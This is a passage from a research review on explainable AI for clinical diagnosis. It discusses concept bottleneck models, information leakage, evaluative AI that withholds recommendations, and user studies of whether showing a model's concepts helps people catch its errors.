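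Critics reply that a drug's effects carry over to new hospitals better than a model's accuracy does. They cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed experts during training but couldn't grade many images from a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor. This example supports local testing more than it supports explanations, since a list of findings would not have made those images gradable. Blackman and Veerapen also note that a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation.

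Another case in the review better supports readable models. A model treated asthma as protective against severe pneumonia, because patients with asthma had received aggressive intensive care. Anyone who could read the model would have reason to question this. London, who puts accuracy first, replies that a model with fuller treatment data would have learnt how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. Both points can be true, since reading the model reveals the problem and better data fixes it. A developer could also find this error before any clinician used the model.

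*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* presents explanations as a way to settle disagreements between clinicians and AI, but says that this will work mostly for systematic errors rather than random ones. Errors that affect a single patient are harder to find through explanations. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends explanations, responding to experts who question their reliability and their place in guidelines and standards.

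Validation estimates how often the system is right but doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Fok and Weld point out that a policy based only on past performance can't make a team better than its better member. In the formula, a user who rejects answers at random has r equal to s, and if the AI is right more than half the time, each random rejection lowers the expected accuracy. To do better, the user needs information about the case at hand, which may come from concepts or from examining the patient.

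A direct test would keep the AI's answers the same and vary only what clinicians see, as *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends. Since a would not change, any difference in accuracy would come from r and s. The editorial also recommends measuring decision time, which would show whether clinicians have time to check.

### Showing the evidence and withholding the answer

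Findings that support one diagnosis don't show that it is the best one. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a user who must decide which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They expect that drawing the route to the recommended exit would help little, since the user would still have to find the routes to the other two. Drawing all three routes would make the comparison easy. Diagnosis is often similar, because a finding that fits melanoma may fit another disease equally well.

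Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a design for this problem called *evaluative AI*, in which the system presents evidence for and against several possible answers without necessarily recommending one. Miller compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you points for and against it.

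Miller's sketch of a skin cancer tool starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. The user selects one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma. The screen then lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itching and recent colour change). Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who kept an open mind about every option did little better than those who fixated on one.

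The evidence can be given a number. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the *weight of evidence*, which compares how common a finding is with and without the disease:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the finding if the diagnosis is true / probability of the finding if it is false)

If a finding appears in 60 per cent of melanomas and 20 per cent of other lesions, its weight is log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1 in favour of melanoma. A finding that is equally common in both groups has a weight of 0, and one that is rarer in melanomas has a negative weight. A clinician can disregard a heavily weighted item that has no medical relevance, such as dense hair in the photograph.

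Le and colleagues tested this approach with 302 lay people, who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. Some participants saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, while others saw the evidence for all three price bands but no prediction. Participants who saw no prediction agreed with the model on 53 per cent of the houses it got wrong, compared with 74 per cent for those who saw one. They also disagreed with it on more of the houses it got right, 24 per cent compared with 18 per cent. Their probability estimates were better, and they took no longer.

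That balance depends on how often the model is wrong, and in this experiment it was wrong on half the houses. Per 100 houses, hiding the prediction led participants to avoid about ten wrong answers and lose about three right ones. If the same rates held for a model that was right 80 per cent of the time, they would avoid about four wrong answers and lose about five right ones. *Beyond Recommender*, a 2024 study, found a similar pattern. An AI that analysed the options without recommending one reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance when its performance was low, but direct recommendations led to less under-reliance when its performance was high.

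Withholding the answer also doesn't protect users from misleading evidence. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence for a medium price was positive, and every participant who saw it chose medium, though the price was actually high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against. The 375 lay participants estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those who had this evaluative tool, those who saw a recommendation, and those who had no help. Participants with the evaluative tool took about 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation. Only 63 per cent of the participants with the tool opened the evidence in every round. Miller had acknowledged that people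 might ignore the evidence, and recommended the approach for infrequent decisions with serious consequences.

Evidence from clinicians is more limited. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that shows concept-based evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, but a demonstration can't show whether dermatologists make better decisions with it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight physicians diagnosed ten real patients with seizures or blackouts and assessed explanations in the form of arguments. With eight participants, the study could detect only a large effect on decisions.

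The closest thing to a clinical test is a much larger experiment on treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases. They chose a combination of fluids and blood pressure drugs from 14 to 16 options that five experts had already rated. Each physician saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

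Physicians chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1 per cent of decisions without AI, 56.3 per cent when the AI gave a single recommendation, 47.9 per cent when it listed options to consider and 42.9 per cent when it listed options to avoid. The single recommendation did significantly better than the options to avoid, but no display differed significantly from no AI. One physician who saw several options wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The experiment tested lists of options rather than evidence for and against them, so it doesn't refute Miller, but it is evidence against the idea that less direct advice automatically protects a physician's judgement.

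The recommendations were poor, and always following them would have produced a top-rated choice in only 31.8 per cent of decisions. Physicians often improved on a weak recommendation by choosing a similar treatment, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the drugs. The team-accuracy formula does not account for this, because it assumes that the user either accepts or rejects the answer.

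## Whether a model's findings are accurate and drive its diagnosis

Researchers can test a model's findings without involving users. They compare the findings with expert annotations to check their accuracy, and they change the findings and observe how the diagnosis changes to check whether the findings drive it.

Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 with two tasks. In one, models graded arthritis from knee X-rays on a four-step scale, using ten findings such as bone spurs. In the other, models identified 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training g and f. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concept values. In *sequential* training, f learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's usual mistakes. In *joint* training, g and f learn at the same time, and the predicted concepts can drift from their annotations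 where that improves the label prediction.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knees. The sequential and joint models had a root mean square error of 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network that predicted the grade directly. This measure penalises large mistakes more than small ones. On the birds, the bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network, which misidentified 17.5 per cent. The joint model misidentified about 20 per cent and the other two bottleneck models about 24 per cent.

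Koh and colleagues then replaced some predicted concepts with the true values and had the model recompute the label. Replacing two of the ten knee findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models did slightly worse than the others before any correction but best with all ten findings corrected, because f had learnt from true values. One joint model, whose training gave the concepts very little weight (λ = 0.01), became slightly worse when given the true findings.

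A program simulated these corrections by copying the "true" values from the dataset, in an order that the team had worked out on separate X-rays. No radiologist reviewed the model's output or chose what to correct. These values were mostly one radiologist's readings, and radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade, so the values were bound to be informative about it. The improvement is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what radiologists' corrections would achieve. Koh and colleagues say that more careful human studies are needed to show that a radiologist and a model do better together than either does alone.

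### Right labels from wrong findings

A model can reach the right diagnosis from the wrong findings. For example, the melanoma model might detect grey patterns in a real melanoma but miss its black dots and report thick lines that aren't there. The diagnosis is right, but if a dermatologist removes the thick lines without adding the dots, the model's diagnosis changes to nevus.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares how often models get every finding right with how often they get the final label right. One task was to predict an early warning score for hospital patients, which rises as vital signs become abnormal. Severely low blood pressure adds three points, for example, and a mild fever adds one. A model trained to predict the findings and the score together, with little weight on the findings, got all 22 findings right in 32.1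 per cent of test records and the score right in 47.9 per cent. So at least 15.8 per cent of records had a correct score but at least one wrong finding, which is about a third of all the correct scores. In a bird identification task, the same kind of model named the right species 82.1 per cent of the time but got every attribute right in only 0.1 per cent of cases.

This measure is strict because one wrong attribute out of 112 makes the whole list count as wrong. Averages look much better. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model got only about 3 per cent of individual attributes wrong, but that is still more than three errors per bird on average. If a clinical screen showed ten findings, each correct 95 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, about 40 per cent of patients would have at least one wrong finding.

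### Findings missing from the list

Even a perfectly accurate list may not contain enough to determine the diagnosis. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score for this:

completeness = information about the label in the concepts / information about the label in the concepts and the image together

A score of 1 means that the image adds nothing once the concepts are known. A lower score means that the image holds relevant information that no concept on the list describes. In that case, a model that uses only the concepts could still give the wrong label after a clinician has corrected every finding on the screen.

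Havasi and colleagues' remedy is a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no values that the model learns for itself, without clinical names. Developers can switch the channel off when the model makes a prediction. In the tests, correcting the named concepts still worked well with the channel in place. A display could in principle show the diagnosis with and without the side channel. If the two differed, the clinician would know that the diagnosis depends on something other than the named concepts.

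### Leakage

Without a side channel, a model may pass the missing information through the named concepts. Concept values are usually probabilities, such as 0.83 for "grey patterns", and the exact number can carry information that the name does not.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an extreme example of leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true concept values were always "no" and a model using them could only guess. Their model was right 69 per cent of the time. The probability that g, the concept predictor, gave for "four" varied with the shape of the digit, and f, the label predictor, had learnt to use that variation. The team had trained g first, without reference to odd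 and even numbers, so joint training did not cause the leak.

In a second experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When exactly one of those two was true, the label depended on the third. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999, which means it had encoded the third fact in its values for the other two.

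Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found the same problem on knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained models with only one of the ten findings at a time. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single finding gave an error of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the finding. Joint models with one finding had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten. A radiologist would see one named finding and an accurate grade, and would wrongly conclude that the finding explained the grade. Independent models mostly had errors close to those from the true finding.

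Leakage also makes corrections unpredictable. Suppose a model turns its score into a probability with the same formula as the earlier three-concept example, but has only one concept:

score = −4 + 4.5c

For one patient, the model gives the finding a value c of 0.83. The score is −0.265 and the probability of disease is 0.43, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the label is "no disease". The clinician looks for the finding and confirms that it is there, which sets c to 1. The score rises to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, so the label changes to "disease" even though the clinician agreed with the model about the finding.

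Some increase is reasonable, because the confirmation removes a 17 per cent doubt. But if f is right about patients who certainly have the finding (0.62) and patients who certainly lack it (0.02), the probability before the confirmation should have been 0.83 × 0.62 + 0.17 × 0.02 = 0.52. *Hard* bottleneck models do this calculation. Their f accepts only "present" or "absent", and the model averages its outputs over the possible lists. Confirming the finding then raises the probability from 0.52 to 0.62 without changing the label.

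With leakage, the flip can be a mistake. In training, g may have learnt to output about 0.83 for patients who have the finding but not the disease, and about 0.95 for patients who have both. Setting the value to 1 erases that difference. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, sequential and joint models that used probabilities became less accurate as true concept values replaced predicted ones, while hard models improved.

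Hard models predicted each concept separately, so they could report combinations that never occur. Havasi and colleagues let the model use the concepts it had already predicted to predict the next one. On bird images, this raised the share of concept lists that were completely correct from 68.0 to 81.4 per cent. Label accuracy rose from 79.5 to 81.7 per cent, within about a percentage point of the best leaky model.

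### Unfamiliar images and the defence of leakage

Many newer models leak by design, sending f extra information from the image alongside the concepts to make up for an incomplete concept list. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that this can backfire on images unlike the training data. When they added slight random noise to the images, a leaky model remained significantly less accurate than on clean images even after they corrected every concept. A plain bottleneck model reached the same accuracy on both, because once every concept is corrected, nothing from the noisy image reaches f. A clinical equivalent would be a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. Corrections should be most useful there, but in a leaky model they may help less than expected.

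Their own model, MixCEM, multiplies the extra information by 1 − H, where H measures how uncertain the concept prediction is. The factor is 0.92 at a concept probability of 0.99 and zero at 0.5. The method therefore relies on the network being less certain about unfamiliar images, as it was in these experiments.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) nevertheless argues for tolerating some leakage, because complete lists of concepts are rare outside test datasets and a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list may be too inaccurate to use. With 22 of the 112 bird attributes, a strict model identified 47.6 per cent of birds correctly, while a model with 500 extra unnamed values identified 73.3 per cent. The leaky model predicted the named attributes almost as well (an AUC of 0.937 versus 0.939) and gained more from corrections. This depended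 on adding a third term to the sum that joint training minimises, the error on the label when every concept is correct.

Without that term, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections. With it, the leaky model also weighted the concepts much as the strict one did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs, compared with 4.5 for two strict models that differed only in their random starting point.

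This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin accuracy or corrections, at least for birds, but weaker evidence that a user can check the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. An incomplete list can't fully account for the species, but the strict model's answer depends only on the listed concepts, so a user who has checked them all has checked everything the answer rests on. In the leaky model, the extra 26 points of accuracy come from information that no user can see. Leakage may therefore raise the model's own accuracy (a in the team-accuracy formula) while making it harder for clinicians to spot its wrong answers.

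### Whether the name matches what the network detects

A model's prediction of a concept can match the annotation without measuring what the concept's name describes. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of a photograph influenced each predicted bird attribute. "Wing pattern" responded to the whole bird, and "leg colour" did not respond to the leg, even in independent models. They caution that heat maps may be a poor way to test this. But the bird annotations also make the problem more likely, because Koh and colleagues used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same attributes. A network can therefore do well by recognising the species and reporting its usual leg colour. The knee annotations describe individual X-rays, so they don't allow the same shortcut.

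A skin model might report "irregular border" for most large lesions because large lesions often had irregular borders in its training data. A dermatologist who sees that a large lesion's border is irregular could take this as confirmation of the model's finding, although the finding was based on the lesion's size. The same model may miss the irregular border of a small melanoma.

*Grounding* means tying each concept to the part of the image that shows it. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with GenCBM, which uses a network to redraw a lesion several times with one concept made stronger or weaker, then marks the areas that change consistently. A dermatologist could then see whether "grey patterns" refers to the grey part of the lesion or to a hair beside it. The published examples look more precise than ordinary heat maps,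 but the paper gives no score for how well the marked areas match expert outlines.

Concept names are least reliable when nobody has annotated the concepts. In a *label-free* model, a language model proposes the list of concepts, and a second model, trained on images and captions, estimates how well each concept fits each image. This saves experts a great deal of time. However, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on everyday images in which a label-free model remained almost as accurate after the researchers shuffled its concept labels. A model that used the meaning of its concepts would have fallen to chance. Supplying the true concepts made the label-free model much less accurate, whereas a clinician making corrections would expect it to improve.

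On medical images, label-free models may also lose accuracy. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs for detecting breast cancer. A label-free model reached an AUC of 0.600 on ultrasound and 0.700 on mammograms, while a standard concept bottleneck model with annotated concepts reached 0.848 and 0.796. A label-free model with an added component that adapts it to medical images reached 0.879 on ultrasound but trailed the standard model on mammograms, at 0.756.

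### Recent medical models

Developers can get concepts from experts without asking them to annotate thousands of images. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes XpertXAI, a chest X-ray model for which a radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the signs of five diseases and of a healthy chest. Software then searched existing radiology reports for matching phrases, leaving out mentions of a sign being absent. A network predicts 17 concepts from the image, and a decision tree, a series of simple tests, turns them into a label. The user sees the two concepts with the highest scores.

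The table gives concept accuracy and label accuracy separately for XpertXAI, the models that Rafferty and colleagues compared it with, and GenCBM. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of actual findings that the model reports. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both shares are high.

| Model | Images | Concept F1 | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.87 |
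| XCBs, which learns its concepts from reports without expert input | chest X-rays | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| CXR-LLaVA, which writes a report | chest X-rays | 0.66 | not reported |
| Ordinary network | chest X-rays | no concepts | 0.74 |
| GenCBM | skin lesions | 0.63 | not reported |
| GenCBM | chest X-rays, different dataset | 0.39 | not reported |

The scores for different datasets are not directly comparable. For XpertXAI, a concept also counts as correct if it appears in the report and is one of the two on display, which is easier than getting all 17 right. XCBs displays five concepts, so it has more chances to name a wrong one. (The paper's F1 scores don't follow from its printed precision and recall, so it must have averaged them differently, and small gaps between models mean little.)

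The skin result is relevant to Chanda and colleagues' melanoma system because GenCBM used the same 3,611 images and the same two-criteria rule. Fang and colleagues found that Chanda and colleagues' model also had an average concept F1 of 0.63. If its precision and recall were both 0.63, 37 of every 100 findings it displayed would be absent according to the annotations, and it would miss 37 of every 100 findings that were present. Dermatologists themselves may disagree about some of these cases, but a dermatologist using such a system should still expect to correct findings often.

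Rafferty and colleagues also compared XpertXAI with three kinds of heat map for an ordinary network. The heat maps rarely agreed with one another, and on 921 X-rays they often missed the areas that radiologists had outlined. One radiologist rated explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The heat maps mostly scored 0. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy X-ray and most of those with cancer, and its main fault was confusing masses with nodules.

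The comparison favours XpertXAI in some ways. Heat maps and lists of words look different, so the radiologist could not rate them blind. Some of the concepts also restate the diagnosis. The concept for a healthy chest is "unremarkable", so a perfect score on healthy X-rays shows only that the model recognised them as healthy. The only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what cardiomegaly means. Such findings are no easier to check than the diagnosis itself. "Mass" and "nodule" are more useful, because they give the radiologist something specific to look for.

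XpertXAI may have predicted labels more accurately than the ordinary network because it also learnt from phrases in the reports, rather than because it has a bottleneck. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, a network with no bottleneck that learnt the concepts as a side task also beat one that learnt only the label.

Harmanani and colleagues tested the bottleneck more directly. Their system, MedCBR, predicts concepts and the label separately from the same image features. A language model then uses both, along with the relevant clinical guideline, to write an explanation. Changing a concept could change the explanation but not the diagnosis. MedCBR reached an AUC of 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammograms. A version that computed the label from the concepts, with the same guideline-based training, reached 0.920 and 0.831. A hospital might accept these small losses in return for findings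 that drive the diagnosis. On bird images the loss was much larger, with accuracy falling from 86.1 to 72.9 per cent.

The same study shows that a fluent explanation is little evidence of accuracy. A radiologist scored explanations of 20 cases for how well they interpreted and combined the findings. On ultrasound, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 100 per cent on both, but it detected only 30 per cent of the cancers and identified none of the benign lesions as benign. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that such models select findings that allow a straightforward explanation, whether or not the image supports them. A clinician who checked only whether the reasoning followed the guideline would have approved the model's explanations.

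### Corrections from people who make mistakes

Real clinicians will sometimes replace a correct concept with a wrong one. Espinosa Zarlenga cites *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a model that learns when to hand a decision to an expert who may be wrong.

An invented example shows why this could help. A model and a dermatologist each judge from images whether 100 lesions have grey patterns. On the 70 clear images, the model is right 68 times and the dermatologist 63 times. On the 30 blurred images, the model is right 18 times and the dermatologist 24 times. Overall, the model gets 86 findings right and the dermatologist gets 87. Using the model's answers for the clear images and the dermatologist's for the blurred ones gives 68 + 24 = 92 correct findings, and the dermatologist reviews only 30 images instead of 100.

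To learn where to draw that line, the model needs both the true values and examples of clinicians' own readings, including their mistakes. The line also depends on who is reading, because a model trained on experienced dermatologists' readings might pass a general practitioner findings that they can't recognise.

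## Experiments with lay people: the label alone or with its concepts

Bogani and colleagues tested whether people decide better when they see a model's concepts, in two experiments with a total of 705 members of the British public. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow, two similar North American birds.

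The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. One group worked without AI, and another saw only the AI's label. The other two saw the label and six concepts, each in a box that was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. Only one of these groups could click a box to change the concept and update the label. The sparrow concepts were visible features such as "striped chest" and "white throat". The email concepts described tone and purpose, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone".

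Each participant judged ten items and got no feedback on their answers. The AI was right on eight, so a participant who copied every label would have scored 80 per cent.

| Support | Correct answers, emails | Correct answers, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three groups with AI did significantly better than the group without it, and they did not differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without AI, while the label-only group did not. However, neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, and chance could explain the gap of three or four points, so the result does not show that adding concepts helped. None of the groups did much better than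 they would have by copying the AI.

In the sparrow experiment, Bogani and colleagues excluded 38 per cent of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the group without AI. To refill the groups, they did not assign the last 151 recruits completely at random. The results were the same when they analysed only the first 400 people. But if inattentive people are also worse at judging sparrows, the exclusions made the group without AI look better than it should, and the experiment may understate the benefit of AI support.

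### When the AI was wrong

On the emails that the AI misclassified, people who saw only the label were right 55 per cent of the time, and people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time. The difference was just significant (p = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The overall averages imply that both groups scored about 87 per cent on the emails that the AI got right. So the concepts helped people overrule wrong labels without making them reject more right ones, as the "checkable concepts" did in the earlier invented example. The totals in the table are close because the AI misclassified only a fifth of the emails, and by the team-accuracy formula a gain of 13 points on that fifth adds only 2.6 points overall.

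This result is the best evidence for concepts in either experiment, but it rests on only six misclassified emails. It was also weaker among people with editable concepts, who saw the same boxes but had a smaller advantage over the label-only group on these emails, one that was not significant. The group with fixed concepts did no better on them than people without AI, so the concepts seem to have kept wrong labels from misleading people rather than helped them see something they would otherwise have missed.

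The sparrow results look more like the "persuasive concepts" in that example. When the AI was right, people scored 74 per cent without AI, 85 per cent with the label alone, 90 per cent with fixed concepts and 89 per cent with editable ones. When it was wrong, people with editable concepts scored 60 per cent. Judging from the averages, people without AI scored roughly 70 per cent in those cases, and people with the label alone or with fixed concepts scored 50 to 55 per cent. None of the differences when the AI was wrong was significant, though the apparent harm from fixed concepts compared with no AI came close (p = 0.058).

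The results may differ because most people have some experience of fraudulent emails to check the concepts against, while few have any experience of sparrows. Bogani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Who edited the concepts

People who could edit the concepts were more likely to change those the model had got wrong than those it had got right. On sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones. On emails, they changed 22 and 9 per cent. They still left most of the model's mistakes alone, even when the mistake was visible in a photograph. The difference between sparrows and emails is probably due in part to the email concepts being vaguer. When two of the researchers annotated independently, they agreed on 90 per cent of the sparrow concepts but only 74 per cent of the email concepts.

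The display also didn't show how strongly the model had detected each concept. Two identical rows of boxes could therefore have different labels, as the instructions warned, and people couldn't always tell from the boxes why an edit had or hadn't changed the label.

About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, the editable group's accuracy on sparrows rose from 83 to 86 per cent, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79 per cent (p = 0.049). They conclude that active use appears crucial to getting the full benefit of a concept bottleneck model.

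Self-selection weakens this comparison. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but participants chose whether to click. Those who did may have been more careful and might have scored well with any display. The averages imply that those who never clicked scored about 77 per cent. The label-only group presumably had careless members too, but they had nothing to click, so nobody could identify and exclude them. The analysis therefore compares the more active two-thirds of one group with all of the other.

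Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the full explanation, because excluding the people who never edited the concepts did not improve the email results to a comparable extent. But the email results did improve. The odds of a correct judgement (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.65 times as high with editable concepts as without AI when everyone was included, and 2.04 times as high after the exclusion. On sparrows, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. Self-selection would produce a rise in both experiments, and the rise could be larger on sparrows simply because being careful helps more in an unfamiliar task.

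Another of their results supports their claim better. People identified 88 per cent of sparrows correctly when they edited a concept and 79 per cent when they didn't. The difference remained among people who edited at least once, so differences between careful and careless people can't easily explain it. But people may have edited when they could see a bird's features clearly, and might have been right about those birds anyway. On emails, accuracy was about the same with and without an edit.

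Random assignment allows a fair comparison between everyone given fixed concepts and everyone given editable ones. Accuracy on sparrows was 82 per cent with fixed concepts and 83 per cent with editable ones, and accuracy on emails was 83 per cent in both groups. Being able to edit therefore added little on average. To measure the effect of editing itself, researchers could require a randomly chosen group to review every concept.

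Even among active users, most of the benefit on sparrows came from following correct labels more often, which accounted for about five of the seven points by which they beat the label-only group. Active users scored 91 per cent when the AI was right, significantly more than the label-only group's 85 per cent, but their advantage when the AI was wrong was not significant. This is an improvement, but it is a reduction in under-reliance, whereas the main argument for concepts is that they help people catch errors.

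Trust did not differ significantly between the groups with AI in either experiment. But people who edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group with one of the eight questionnaire statements, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user." Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group. The statement was true, since the AI scored 80 per cent and people without it scored 76 and 73. Seeing the model's mistaken concepts may have made people trust it too little, although self-selection could also affect this result.

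### Three proposed conditions for a benefit

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts are most likely to help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people interact with the model. Each condition is plausible. A person who is sure of an answer, for example, has little reason to look at the AI's explanation. The editing rates support the second condition, because people were better at spotting the model's mistakes when the concepts were visible features.

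But the two experiments can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of clarity, because the emails were familiar and had vague concepts, while the sparrows were unfamiliar and had clear ones. Separating them would also require a familiar task with clear concepts and an unfamiliar task with vague ones. The tasks also differed more in how hard they felt than in how hard they were. People gave the highest confidence rating to 25 per cent of their email answers and 12 per cent of their sparrow answers, but unaided accuracy differed by only three percentage points.

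The result on misclassified emails also fits this account poorly, because none of the three conditions held: the task was familiar, the concepts were vague, and nobody in that group could edit them. It is the only significant advantage of concepts over the label alone that did not depend on excluding participants.

### Concepts as lessons

Everyone in the sparrow experiment saw three example photographs of each species. Only the groups with concepts then read a list of the six features, with a definition of each and the species it indicated. This was a short lesson in identifying the birds, and it may account for some of their advantage. A fifth group with the list but no AI would have shown how much of the advantage came from the lesson.

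*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) tested more directly whether concepts can teach. Novices played a game alone, watched an expert AI play, and then played alone again. For the board game Connect 4, there were 75 players in five groups. Two groups saw the AI's moves with explanations built from concepts, for example that a move blocks the opponent from winning. These players improved by 0.26 points per move when the explanations came from rules written by experts and by 0.22 when a model chose them. The other three groups did slightly worse than before. One had seen only the moves, one had also seen an announcement of each move, and one had also seen a numerical value for each move, so extra information alone was not enough to improve play.

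In Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft, people who saw the full list of concepts did no better afterwards than people who saw no explanation. The listed reasons were the same at almost every moment, since nearly every action slowed the craft or reduced its tilt. Das and colleagues then filtered out concepts that did not matter at a given moment and grouped repeated steps into one instruction. Only the version with both changes produced a significant improvement over no explanation. For a clinical display, this suggests showing the findings relevant to the case instead of every finding the model can detect.

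Players in all the groups tended to believe they had improved, including those who hadn't, so asking people whether explanations taught them something is a poor test. The experiments had only 15 people in each group. Bogani and colleagues point out that the experiments measured what people could do after the AI was removed, which is different from how well they decide with its advice on the screen.

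### How many concepts people can use

Bogani and colleagues kept their lists to six concepts partly because of an experiment in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the experiment, 125 online workers tried to predict how a model had classified photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Some of them marked each concept on a list of 8, 16 or 32 as present or absent. The page used their marks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, and the workers then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. The rest saw example photographs instead of concepts.

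| Explanation | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People spent more time in total on longer lists but less on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with eight concepts and 1.4 with 32. With longer lists, they also missed more of what was in the picture. The extra concepts did not help them predict the model's answer, and even the short list was barely better than example photographs, which took less time.

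When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to weigh simplicity against completeness, 82 per cent chose a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 per cent chose 64. The researchers recommend no more than 32, based on what people said they preferred, but recognition had already fallen by more than ten points between 8 concepts and 16. The 112 attributes in Koh and colleagues' bird model would be far too many to check by hand.

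Trust may depend more on whether the concepts are correct than on how many there are. In *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026), 50 people saw images alongside the concepts that various models had detected, and used those concepts to judge whether each model had classified the image correctly. People placed more trust in models whose displayed concepts were more often correct, with a correlation of 0.94. The models' actual accuracy predicted trust poorly, and more accurate models even tended to be trusted less. The number of concepts had no separate effect once the analysis included a score that rewards correct concepts, short lists and accurate labels. Because that score already takes list length into account, the analysis can't show that long lists are harmless. It also concerns trust, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that people recognise fewer concepts on a longer list.

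Wrong concepts can therefore make people trust a model less even when its label is right. Bogani and colleagues found signs of this in an exploratory analysis of the sparrows that the AI classified correctly. With fixed boxes, people tended to reject the right label more often as the number of wrong concepts rose from none to two. They did not do so with editable boxes, and the difference between the two trends was only just significant. Perhaps people who could correct a concept saw that the label stayed the same and stopped worrying about the mistake.

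### What carries over to clinicians

Specialists already know what to look for, so the part of the benefit that came from learning this should mostly disappear for them. Concepts could help general practitioners and trainees as they helped novices identify sparrows, with the same danger that a wrong list of concepts would convince them.

Specialists also have their own view of the case and of each finding before the AI offers one. They know the subject, and they may disagree with one another about whether a finding is present. In these respects their work is closer to the email task than to the sparrow task, even though their findings are visual. If the comparison holds, concepts may help specialists resist a wrong label, as in the email task, while the ability to edit them adds little. Specialists who are confident in their own diagnosis might also ignore the concepts.

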